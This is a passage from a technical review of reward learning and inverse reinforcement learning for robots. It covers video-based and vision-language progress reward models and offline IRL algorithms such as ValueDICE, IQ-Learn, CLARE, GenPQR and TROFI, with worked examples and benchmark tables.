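| Pouring, 2 stages | 65.9% | 91.6% | 31.1% | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Pouring, 3 stages | 52.9% | 58.8% | 25.1% | 40.0% | 49.6% |

The method identified two stages well, but with three stages of pouring it did only slightly better than random boundaries placed in the right order. The last column shows results for an ordinary classifier trained on all 1.45 million activations. It did slightly better than the Gaussians in every case, so these results do not favour the probabilistic model over a simpler alternative.

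The rewards were sensible for some awkward test videos, including one in which the glass was already full. In another, the reward stayed flat while liquid filled the glass, probably because the liquid was transparent. The reward for a hand on the door handle was often noisy or wrong. The camera viewpoint was the same throughout.

For the robot test, a person guided a seven-joint arm through opening a door. The recording contained the robot's positions but no images, and a controller that followed it succeeded about 10% of the time. The reward came from separate videos, some showing a human hand or a different door. The researchers then used PI², a policy search algorithm that runs a batch of trials and moves the motor commands towards those with the highest rewards. The robot reached a 100% success rate after 11 iterations of ten trials each. It learned about as quickly as with a reward from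 a motion sensor attached to the door handle.

The videos therefore replaced the sensor, and the reward was learned offline, but learning the policy still took 110 robot trials and a starting demonstration that sometimes worked. The researchers note that this form of PI² depends on such demonstrations to learn complex tasks efficiently. The search would have had much less to learn from if the first controller had never opened the door.

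### Distances to a goal image

In 2017, Sermanet and others introduced time-contrastive networks, which address the limitation of a fixed viewpoint by training an image network on videos of the same scene from several cameras. Training makes the features of frames filmed at the same moment from different angles more similar, and those of frames from different moments less similar. The distance between two frames' features then depends more on what is happening than on where the camera is. A robot can earn reward by keeping the features of its own frames close to those of a demonstration.

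Value-implicit pre-training (VIP), from 2022, learns a distance from large collections of human video. It treats each clip as a successful attempt to reach its final frame. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that the distance between the current image and a goal image reflects how readily the goal can be reached. If $d$ is this distance, VIP's reward for a step from image $s$ to image $s'$ is

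$$r = d(s, \text{goal}) - d(s', \text{goal}).$$

Without discounting, the rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. Standing still, or moving away and coming back, therefore gives a total reward of zero. Each reward has the form of the shaping term in adversarial IRL, with $\Phi = -d$.

VIP needs no actions and no separate reward training for a new task, only a goal image. But a goal image does not indicate which of its details matter, a problem that Sermanet and colleagues raised in 2016. If the lighting changes, an open door may look quite unlike the one in the goal image. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, note that such distances often have no calibrated scale and become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes.

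### How simple can a distance reward be?

If a robot's state is already available as numbers, a reward can compare it directly with one or a few demonstrations. Many recent methods do this with optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the learner's states to the expert's. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested whether the matching is worth the trouble. They compared four rules, each of which pays the learner minus some distance to the demonstration:

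- Min-Dist uses the distance to the nearest expert state, at whatever point in the demonstration it occurs.
- Optimal transport requires every expert state to receive an equal share of the matching, but ignores the order of the states.
- TemporalOT also requires matched states to occur at similar times.
- Seg-Match divides the demonstration into as many segments as the learner has steps and uses the nearest state in the corresponding segment.

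Suppose the expert moves along a line through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average distances for three learners are:

| Learner's positions | Min-Dist | Optimal transport | Seg-Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under Min-Dist, a learner that never leaves the starting position scores as well as the expert. Optimal transport penalizes this learner because the expert's later positions must also be matched. Only Seg-Match penalizes visiting the right positions in the wrong order.

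Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 23 offline datasets, with one demonstration each, and on nine online robot-arm tasks, with two demonstrations each. The table gives average scores. For the offline datasets, the policies were trained with implicit Q-learning, an algorithm for fixed datasets, and a score of 100 is roughly expert level. The online scores are success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Cloning | Min-Dist | Optimal transport | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | True reward |
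|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, offline | 50.4 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| Hand manipulation, offline | 16.1 | 16.1 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Mazes, offline | 17.2 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| Robot-arm tasks, online | | 0 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 20.8 |

Offline, the choice of rule made little difference, and Min-Dist did better than optimal transport overall. Online, Min-Dist failed on every task, as expected from the stationary learner. This weakness probably doesn't show offline because the algorithm keeps the policy close to the logged actions, which already include useful movement. The online figure for Seg-Match is with rewards smoothed over time. Without smoothing, Seg-Match averaged 45.9%, still above optimal transport on all nine tasks.

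The true reward's low online score is understandable because that reward signalled only success. A learner that never succeeded by chance had nothing to learn from, while the distance rewards gave it feedback at every step.

The offline set-up favoured distance rewards because the researchers chose the trajectory with the highest true reward in each dataset as the demonstration, so the dataset always covered the expert's states. Results also depended on the learning algorithm. With ReBRAC, another offline algorithm, and settings tuned for each rule, all four rules averaged about 84 on walking and running, while the true reward reached 88.5. A user without the true reward could not have tuned the settings this way.

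Giving the offline learner more demonstrations made Min-Dist and plain optimal transport worse. With up to 20 demonstrations, a state was more likely to resemble some expert state from the wrong part of the task. The two rules that use time were more robust, but they assume the learner moves at about the expert's speed. A robot that pauses to correct a poor grasp will fall behind the demonstration even if it then does everything right.

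### One reward model for many tasks

Recent work has turned to progress models, which use images or video and a task description to estimate how much of the task is complete. Most are based on vision-language models. They are related to IRL, but Wang, Niu and colleagues explain in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) that the models score the state of the task directly instead of accounting for the expert's behaviour. Training them requires neither knowledge of the dynamics nor comparison with the other trajectories the expert could have chosen.

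Some methods use a general model without further training. Generative value learning gives the model a video's frames in shuffled order and has it estimate the task progress shown in each. *TOPReward* (2026) instead prompts a model to judge whether the robot has completed the task, then uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as its next word to estimate progress and compute the reward.

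Other groups train models specifically to score robots. The main obstacle is that robot datasets contain mostly successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures from successful videos by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They trained models on 45,072 examples to score the end of an episode from 1 to 5. Without the artificial failures, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

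Their larger model had the lowest average error of 22 models, 0.665, on their benchmark of 2,831 examples checked by people. The error was 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, a general model from 2025, and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on over a million trajectories, including many real failures. Failed attempts have no obvious progress labels, so the model also learns to judge which of two videos shows the task done better. They tested it on 976 trajectories from scenes that none of the models had seen in training:

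| Model | Correlation with time, successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Generative value learning | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboDopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both measures have a maximum of 1. The ranking column is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RoboDopamine normally also uses an image of the goal, which it did not have here.

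Time correlation is a weak test because a program that ignored the images and reported the elapsed time would score a perfect 1. When Liang and colleagues trained their model on progress labels alone, it scored 0.93 on time correlation but only 0.31 on ranking. Adding comparisons and failed attempts to the training doubled the ranking score and barely changed the time correlation. Ranking matters more for reinforcement learning because a policy in training mostly fails.

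### Training robots on these rewards

Lee and colleagues used their larger reward model to train a robot arm on two new tasks, for 6,000 steps each. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the rewards. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with human rewards. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the reward model, success reached 45% on the drawer task and 10% on the towel task. Each rate is based on 20 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two reward models is large.

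Liang and colleagues trained a robot using rewards from Robometer, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85% after 10,000 steps, which took at most 45 minutes. With the smaller RoboReward model, the success rate reached 55%. People only had to reset the scene, because Robometer also detected when an episode had succeeded. Liang and colleagues separately used Robometer's rewards to train policies from fixed datasets.

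In the online experiments, as in 2016, the robots needed trials and started from policies that could already do a little of the task. Each query to the reward model also takes time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that large vision-language models are hard to run at every control step.

### States that only look successful

The errors that matter most are high scores for failures, because reinforcement learning will reinforce the behavior that earned them. Lee and colleagues found several such errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one video, the gripper slipped to the side of a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another, the robot held a toy above the towel instead of placing it there, and the model gave it full marks. The model also made the opposite error, giving 2 out of 5 to a video in which the robot opened the drawer.

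When the researchers asked the model to describe the video of the closed drawer, it correctly identified the objects but also described a firm grasp and a pull that never happened. They suggest that it filled in what usually happens in such a task instead of following what the robot did. Liang and colleagues found a different error in RoboReward, which often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. In their experiment, these rewards also ended episodes early, so the robot learned to repeat the mistake.

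Training labels can contribute to such errors. Many progress models learn from successful videos in which frame $t$ of $T$ has the label $t/T$. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the labels keep rising while the cup is on the floor. According to Liu and colleagues, models trained this way tend to predict steady progress for robots that have stalled or failed.

Better labels require data that includes mistakes. Wang and colleagues released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, in which annotators marked the stages and the frames where something went wrong. The target progress falls during an error and rises again during recovery. But every recording ends in success, so the dataset has no examples of tasks the robot failed to complete.

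Wang and colleagues also address stages that look alike. If a frame is equally likely to come from 20% or 80% of the way through a task, a model that averages the possibilities outputs 50%, which is wrong either way. Their model retains information from earlier frames and predicts a probability for each level of progress. It picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. It tracked progress more accurately than an earlier stage-based model on both tasks.

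The newest of these models, Yuheng (November 2026), uses something like the stages of 2016. The user picks a few key frames from one demonstration and assigns each a progress value. The model estimates how well the current image matches each key frame, then averages the progress values using those estimates as weights. If key frames at 0, 0.5 and 1 get probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the estimated progress is 0.55. AI models produced the training labels by following a written scoring guide for each task, rather than by using elapsed time.

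The larger version of Yuheng was trained on 16,321 trajectories, far fewer than Robometer's million, and outperformed earlier open models and GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark balanced across successful, partial, failed and unfinished attempts. Liu and colleagues built that benchmark themselves, and RoboReward and Robometer likewise each ranked first on a benchmark built by their own developers. Yuheng also scores each image separately and averages over the key frames, so when two stages look alike, it can still produce a progress value that fits neither.

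## 2011 to 2026: algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset

Most robots trained on rewards learned from video still had to practise, although learning the reward itself took no trials. Since 2011, researchers have developed algorithms that learn the reward, and often the policy too, from recorded data alone. To learn a reward, these algorithms have to compare the expert's behaviour with other behaviour, but they cannot try out other behaviour without a simulator.

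Relative entropy IRL fills this gap by reweighting whole logged trajectories, but the weights become extremely uneven on long tasks. Most later algorithms work with single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

### Feature expectations from a log

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs the feature expectation of every new policy it considers. In *Batch, off-policy and model-free apprenticeship learning* (2011), Klein, Geist and Pietquin estimated this from logged transitions, with a method called LSTD-μ. Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted features that accumulate after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. It satisfies

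$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mu^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\big].$$

This is the usual equation for a value function, with features in place of the reward. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), a standard way to estimate values from logs, therefore works for features too. The user picks a list of basis functions $\psi(s,a)$. For logged transition $j$, let $\psi_j$ and $\phi_j$ be the basis functions and features of the logged state and action, and let $\psi'_j$ be the basis functions of the next state and the action that $\pi$ would choose there. The estimate is

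$$A = \sum_j \psi_j(\psi_j - \gamma\psi'_j)^\top, \qquad B = \sum_j \psi_j\phi_j^\top, \qquad \hat\mu^\pi(s,a) = (A^{-1}B)^\top\psi(s,a).$$

The policy $\pi$ appears only in $\psi'_j$, so the log can come from a different policy. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm replaces the planner, and the rest of Abbeel and Ng's loop stays the same.

Because the method works with transitions, it can combine parts of different trips. Suppose each of the driver's routes has two legs that meet at a bridge. Before the bridge there is a toll road (1 unit of time, 1 of toll) and a free road (2, 0). After it there is a main street (1, 0) and a back street (2, 0). Route A uses the toll road and the main street, B the free road and the main street, and C the toll road and the back street. Relative entropy IRL failed on the log with five trips on B, five on C and none on A because it can only reweight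 whole trips. But the log does contain both legs of A, in separate trips. With one basis function per leg and no discounting, LSTD-μ finds that the main street adds (1, 0), so the toll road followed by the main street adds up to (2, 1), the total for route A.

LSTD-μ still has to find a new policy in every round. Klein and colleagues removed this step in 2012 with structured classification-based IRL (SCIRL). As Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016) explain in *Density Matching Reward Learning*, SCIRL uses the fact that a linear reward and its action values share the same weights. If the reward is $w \cdot \phi$, taking action $a$ and then behaving like the expert is worth $w \cdot \mu^E(s,a)$. SCIRL has three steps:

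1. Estimate $\mu^E(s,a)$, the expert's feature expectation after each action, for example with LSTD-μ.
2. Train a classifier that scores each action by $w \cdot \mu^E(s,a)$ and gives the expert's action the highest score.
3. Use the classifier's weights $w$ as the reward weights.

In the ten trips, the driver took the main street nine times and the back street once, so the second leg averages (1.1, 0). The average feature totals for the whole trip are then (2.1, 1) when starting on the toll road and (3.1, 0) when starting on the free road. The driver usually starts on the toll road, so the reward must penalize a unit of toll less than a unit of time.

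The expert's log rarely shows what follows any other action, so the first step needs either transitions from another policy or an assumption, such as that a different action only delays the expert by one step. LSTD-μ and SCIRL also need a linear reward.

Choi and colleagues avoid both requirements. They estimate how densely the expert's data cover each state and action. Among rewards of a fixed overall size, they then choose the one with the highest average under that density. Kernel functions make the reward nonlinear, and a formula gives the solution directly. But the reward mostly reflects how often the expert visits each place. For the ten trips, it would be proportional to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A bridge that every driver has to cross would get a high reward even if they all disliked crossing it.

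### Comparing occupancies without running the policy

GAIL compares the learner's occupancy measure with the expert's, and needs fresh trials to sample the learner's. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) removed those trials from the objective in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. Their algorithm, ValueDICE, minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two normalized occupancy measures, $d^\pi$ and $d^E$:

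1. Write the divergence as an optimization over a function $x$:
$$-\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi \Vert d^E) = \min_x\; \log \mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$
The best $x$ is the log ratio of the two occupancies, apart from a constant. The last term is the obstacle, because it averages over the learner's own visits.
2. Substitute $x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$, where the learner chooses $a'$.
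3. Add up this expression along a trajectory. The terms cancel in pairs, because $\nu(s_0,a_0) - \gamma\nu(s_1,a_1) + \gamma\nu(s_1,a_1) - \dots$ leaves only $\nu(s_0,a_0)$.
4. The remaining problem is
$$\max_\pi \min_\nu\; \log \mathbb{E}_{d^E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a) - \gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

The first term uses the expert's transitions, and the second uses starting states. The learner's policy only supplies the actions $a'$ and $a_0$ in states already in the data, so training doesn't require running the policy in the environment. The formula also has no product of ratios along a trajectory.

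ValueDICE needs only demonstrations that include next states, and $\nu$ can be a neural network. Strictly speaking, it is an imitation method, because it never outputs a reward and the log ratio it estimates becomes constant when the learner matches the expert, as GAIL's discriminator does.

Kostrikov and colleagues found that ValueDICE beat behavioural cloning on simulated walking and running tasks when given a single expert trajectory and no trials. They also tested it on a ring of states where the demonstrations covered only three. ValueDICE learned to return to the demonstrated states from anywhere on the ring, which cloning could not do. This requires knowing where moves from the other states lead, which the demonstrations don't show. For cases like this, a second version of the objective mixes in 10% of other recorded data while keeping the expert's policy as the best solution.

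Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, identified weaknesses in ValueDICE. Its objective takes the logarithm of an average, so gradients from small batches are biased, and the substitution in step 2 relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. Kostrikov and colleagues had noticed the bias but found that it made little difference. Sun and colleagues changed the objective and reported recovering the expert's policy from one trajectory with no other data. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using demonstrations from policies trained with different algorithms. ValueDICE's success depended on which policy supplied the demonstrations, and it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

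### Reading the reward off a soft Q-function

The soft Q-function of maximum causal entropy IRL gives the value of each action, including future entropy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learn this function first and calculate the reward from it. With discounting, the equation that defines it is $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ as before. Rearranging gives

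$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Any function $Q$ is therefore the correct soft Q-function for some reward. This turns the search over rewards and policies into a search over one function, with no inner reinforcement learning problem and no adversary:

$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[r - \alpha r^2\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the formula above, and the squared term discourages large rewards. The program evaluates the objective on the expert's transitions, using each recorded next state in place of the expectation, and adjusts $Q$ by gradient ascent. $Q$ can be a neural network, so the reward can be nonlinear. The offline version needs only the expert's transitions. With continuous actions, the sum in $V$ is hard to compute, so a separate policy network replaces it.

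Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn beat earlier methods offline with a single demonstration, and that its rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. But Kang shows that its objective adds very little to behavioural cloning. Along the expert's trajectories, $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ adds up to the value of the starting state. Without the squared term, the objective therefore reduces to the average of $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is the log probability of the expert's actions, the same quantity that cloning maximizes.

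The squared term then breaks ties between rewards that explain the behaviour equally well by favouring small ones. In the bridge example, adding 5 to the value of both streets raises the reward of each street by 5 and lowers the reward of each road before the bridge by 5. Every route keeps its total, so the driver's behaviour is the same. But if the city extends the toll road straight to the destination, the extended road's total is 5 lower under the shifted reward than under the original, which makes it about 150 times less likely relative to the other routes. Nothing in the log can settle which prediction is right, and favouring small rewards adds no evidence about the driver.

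### Learned models and the policies that exploit them

A fourth approach builds a simulator by fitting a model of the dynamics to logged transitions, then runs the usual IRL loop inside it. Transitions from poor policies are useful because they show the results of actions the expert didn't take.

A policy trained in the model may learn to exploit the model's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can predict 99% of transitions correctly and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which the policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Suppose no logged driver has taken route D, which floods. A model fitted to dry roads may predict a toll-free journey of 1 unit along it. Under the maximum entropy reward for the ten trips, that journey has a reward of −1.95, compared with −4.59 for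 A, so the planner chooses the flooded road.

Pessimistic methods apply a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. One way to measure uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. Suppose five models predict a time between 1.9 and 2.1 for A but between 1 and 9 for D. With a penalty equal to the range, D's cost rises to 9.95 and A's only to 4.79, so the planner stays on A. It would stay on A even if D were dry, because the penalty depends on missing data rather than danger.

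Dann and colleagues instead train the model against policies that expose the largest gap between predicted and true value. On continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But part of their method chooses which new data to collect, so it doesn't solve the problem for someone who has only a fixed dataset.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) build pessimism into the learned reward in *CLARE*. Their algorithm takes expert transitions and a larger set of lower-quality, more varied ones. After fitting a dynamics model to everything, it alternates between two steps:

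1. Run the current policy in the model. Lower the reward of the states and actions it visits there, and raise the reward of those in the recorded data.
2. Improve the policy inside the model under the new reward, with an entropy bonus.

The loss for the first step is

$$L(r) = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all data}}[\beta r] + Z\psi(r), \qquad Z = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{all data}}[\beta],$$

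where $\psi$ is a convex penalty on the reward. The weight $\beta(s,a)$ can be different for each recorded pair. If every $\beta$ is zero, the method is maximum entropy IRL inside a learned model. Higher weights keep the policy closer to the data. The reward can be a neural network.

The algorithm's effective target is an occupancy that mixes the expert's data with the whole dataset. If a tenth of the data come from the expert and every $\beta$ is 1, the target is 55% expert and 45% other behaviour. Yue and colleagues derive weights that minimise a bound on the policy's shortfall by balancing this shift towards the whole dataset against model error.

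Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, put the penalty in the policy's objective instead. They train a group of neural networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, and penalize an action by the largest spread that any network predicts. Each round of their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Improve the policy inside the learned model, using the current reward minus the penalty.
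2. Take one expert trajectory from the data and generate one trajectory with the policy in the model.
3. Change the reward's parameters to raise the total reward of the expert's trajectory and lower that of the generated one.

Step 3 follows the maximum entropy gradient but replaces the known dynamics with a pessimistic model. The reward can again be a network. Learning the model requires transitions from outside the demonstrations, but mainly ones near the expert's states and actions.

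Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, using 5,000 expert demonstrations and transitions from D4RL, a public collection of logged data. D4RL's medium datasets come from a partly trained policy and have about a million transitions each. Medium-replay data come from the training run that produced that policy, and medium-expert data combine medium and expert behaviour. Cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations, so each has one score per robot.

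| Robot and extra data | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Zeng and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 2,453 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,046 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,347 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 7,641 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 9,237 | 12,175 |
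| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 11,231 | 12,175 |
| Walker, medium | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 3,989 | 5,384 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 3,995 | 5,384 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 4,201 | 5,384 |

The new method scored highest in six of the nine settings and reached 92% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah with medium-expert data. On Hopper with medium data, it did worse than behavioral cloning. The table omits IQ-Learn because its performance was unstable.

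CLARE's scores on HalfCheetah and Walker conflict with the CLARE paper, which reports large gains over earlier methods. Zeng and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to CLARE imitating the whole dataset when expert data are a small part of it. The 55–45 mixture illustrates this problem, although better weights might reduce it.

Kang considers the penalty the only substantive addition in Zeng and colleagues' method. The rest resembles a method the economists Hotz and Miller published in 1993. The main weakness of both methods is that a model of the dynamics is hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions.

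### Classification and a few regressions

The newest approach, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), divides reward learning into two ordinary prediction problems. It starts from the fact that the log of the expert's policy, $\log\pi(a \mid s)$, is itself a reward that explains the behaviour. Under this reward, $V$ is zero in every state because the action probabilities add up to 1. Every other reward that fits differs from it by a shaping term, so finding a particular one requires extra information.

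The user supplies that information as a normalization. This consists of a reference policy $\eta$ and the average reward $g(s)$ that $\eta$ would earn in each state. In the simplest case, one action, such as doing nothing, has a known reward of zero. The algorithm, GenPQR, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, and take the log of its probabilities, $\hat u(s,a)$.
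2. Start with $Q = 0$. For each logged transition, calculate the target
$$y = \hat u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma\sum_{a'}\eta(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a'),$$
fit a regression that predicts $y$ from the state and action, and use it as the new $Q$. Repeat until $Q$ settles.
3. Calculate the reward:
$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\eta(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a') + g(s).$$

For example, a driver turns left and right equally often. The left turn leads to a junction with two exits, which the driver uses equally often, and the right turn leads to a single exit. The rewards for the right turn, the single exit and one of the two exits are known to be zero, and there is no discounting. The left turn's value is $\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -1.386$ and the right turn's is $\ln 0.5 + \ln 1 = -0.693$, so the left turn's reward is the difference, −0.693. The classifier alone would score the two turns equally. In the maximum entropy model,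 having two exits to choose from is worth $\ln 2 = 0.693$, so a driver who takes both turns equally often must find the left turn less rewarding.

Both prediction steps can use neural networks, so the reward can be nonlinear. The data can be the expert's own transitions, but the expert must take every action some of the time. Nearly deterministic experts cause problems because small errors in estimating tiny probabilities become large errors in their logarithms.

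*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that also needs an action with a known reward. With 200 trajectories and few examples of that action, GenPQR's mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and more examples, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. DeepPQR estimates a key quantity only from transitions with that action, while GenPQR uses all transitions. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. These tests used a synthetic problem with deterministic transitions, so they don't show how well GenPQR would recover rewards from human data.

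The normalization can also come from a second dataset. In one experiment with 20 actions, the main log had no rewards, and another log recorded outcomes but not which actions led to them. The second log gave the average reward in each state. With 5,000 trajectories of this kind, GenPQR's error fell from 0.44, when it relied on the known action, to 0.21.

Kang describes a related algorithm, GLADIUS, that learns $Q$ in a single optimization. It fits the expert's choices and requires $Q$ to satisfy its defining equation for the action with the known reward. Checking that equation by squaring the difference between $Q$ and a target based on the recorded next state is unreliable when outcomes are random. If the next state is worth 0 or 2 with equal chance, even a correct $Q$ has an average squared error of about 1, and training can reduce that error by wrongly moving the two states' estimated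 values closer together. GLADIUS trains a second function to predict the average value of the next state and uses it to subtract this variance. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics.

### From a reward to a policy, offline

A learned reward still has to produce a policy, and offline reinforcement learning can do this without new trials. The program first uses the reward function to label every logged transition. It then estimates the value of each action by training $Q(s,a)$ towards

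$$r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum includes actions that never appear in the log for state $s'$, and an overestimate of any of their values spreads to every state that leads to $s'$.

Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the data. TD3+BC, a widely used example, chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

on average over the log. The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second, a form of behavioural cloning, penalizes distance from the logged action $a$. The factor $\lambda$ adjusts for the overall size of the values. MOPO, which Zeng and colleagues used, trains the policy in a learned model and penalizes uncertain regions instead.

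Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) combine TD3+BC with rankings in *TROFI*, which they developed with video games in mind. A game company may have recorded thousands of players of mixed ability, with no reward function and no expert among them. Instead of demonstrations, TROFI needs someone to rank some of the trajectories from worse to better. It trains a neural network reward so that the better trajectory of each pair has the higher total. If $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$, the model's probability that $\xi_2$ is better than $\xi_1$ is

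$$\frac{e^{R(\xi_2)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)} + e^{R(\xi_2)}}.$$

Reward totals of 1 and 3 give a probability of 0.88 that the one with the higher total is ranked better. In training, the program compares short segments and assumes that each has the same rank as the trajectory it came from. A good segment from a bad game is therefore treated as bad, and these errors average out only over many comparisons.

Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on 12 D4RL datasets for the same three robots. The table shows scores averaged over the robots, where 100 is roughly expert level. ORIL, an earlier method, learns a GAIL-style reward and also received expert demonstrations.

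| Dataset | Cloning all the data | Constant reward | Random reward | ORIL | TROFI | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 26.0 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 71.8 | 70.7 | 63.8 |
| Medium-replay | 20.9 | 27.5 | 11.4 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Medium-expert | 56.4 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 83.9 | 101.1 | 99.2 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 48.2 | 105.9 | 105.6 |

ORIL did badly on the expert datasets because its discriminator could not separate good trajectories from bad ones when nearly all were good.

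TROFI's small lead over the true reward comes partly from how Sestini and colleagues chose its settings. They tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the trajectories and reported the best result for each dataset. With 50% ranked throughout, TROFI averages 82.3 over the 12 datasets, slightly below the true reward's 82.7. With only 5% ranked, it still averages 80.3, so the method would require little human effort. However, they generated the rankings from the true reward, and people would make mistakes in ranking.

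A learned reward can suit an offline algorithm better than the true one. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, the policy scored 55.1 with TROFI's reward and 48.2 with the true reward. Its estimated values also correlated more strongly with actual future rewards, at 0.56 with TROFI's reward and 0.14 with the true reward. Simply rescaling the true reward improved the results obtained with it.

A good policy from an offline algorithm is weak evidence that IRL has found the right reward, since meaningless rewards can also produce one. TD3+BC trained with a constant reward scored 95.1 on Hopper's expert data because it stays close to the logged actions whatever the reward. In a 3D game, the constant reward scored 33.1, compared with 34.5 for TROFI and 34.4 for the true reward.

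### Does any of this beat behavioural cloning?

*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes a strong case that offline IRL has little to add when the only data are the expert's. It repeated the comparison between ValueDICE and cloning with one expert trajectory. ValueDICE again did better, but cloning had done well early in training before getting worse, a sign of overfitting. A small penalty on the network's squared weights fixed this, and cloning then nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE also performed poorly without its own regularizer.

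Regularization may not be the whole explanation, since Kostrikov and colleagues had given cloning the same regularizer as ValueDICE. The cloned policy from 2019, unlike the other, also learned how much to vary its actions, and Li and colleagues found that learning this in the same network hurt cloning. Either way, ValueDICE's advantage came from the setup of the cloning baseline.

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which is that without trials, ValueDICE evaluates its objective only in states the expert visited and so gets no training signal from other states. They prove that the cloning solution is optimal for ValueDICE when the discount factor is zero. For a similar method that uses a different distance, it is the only optimal solution when there is one trajectory and the task is finite. They expect the same for ValueDICE with ordinary discounting but have not proved it.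 In the worst case, no algorithm that has only expert data can do much better than cloning.

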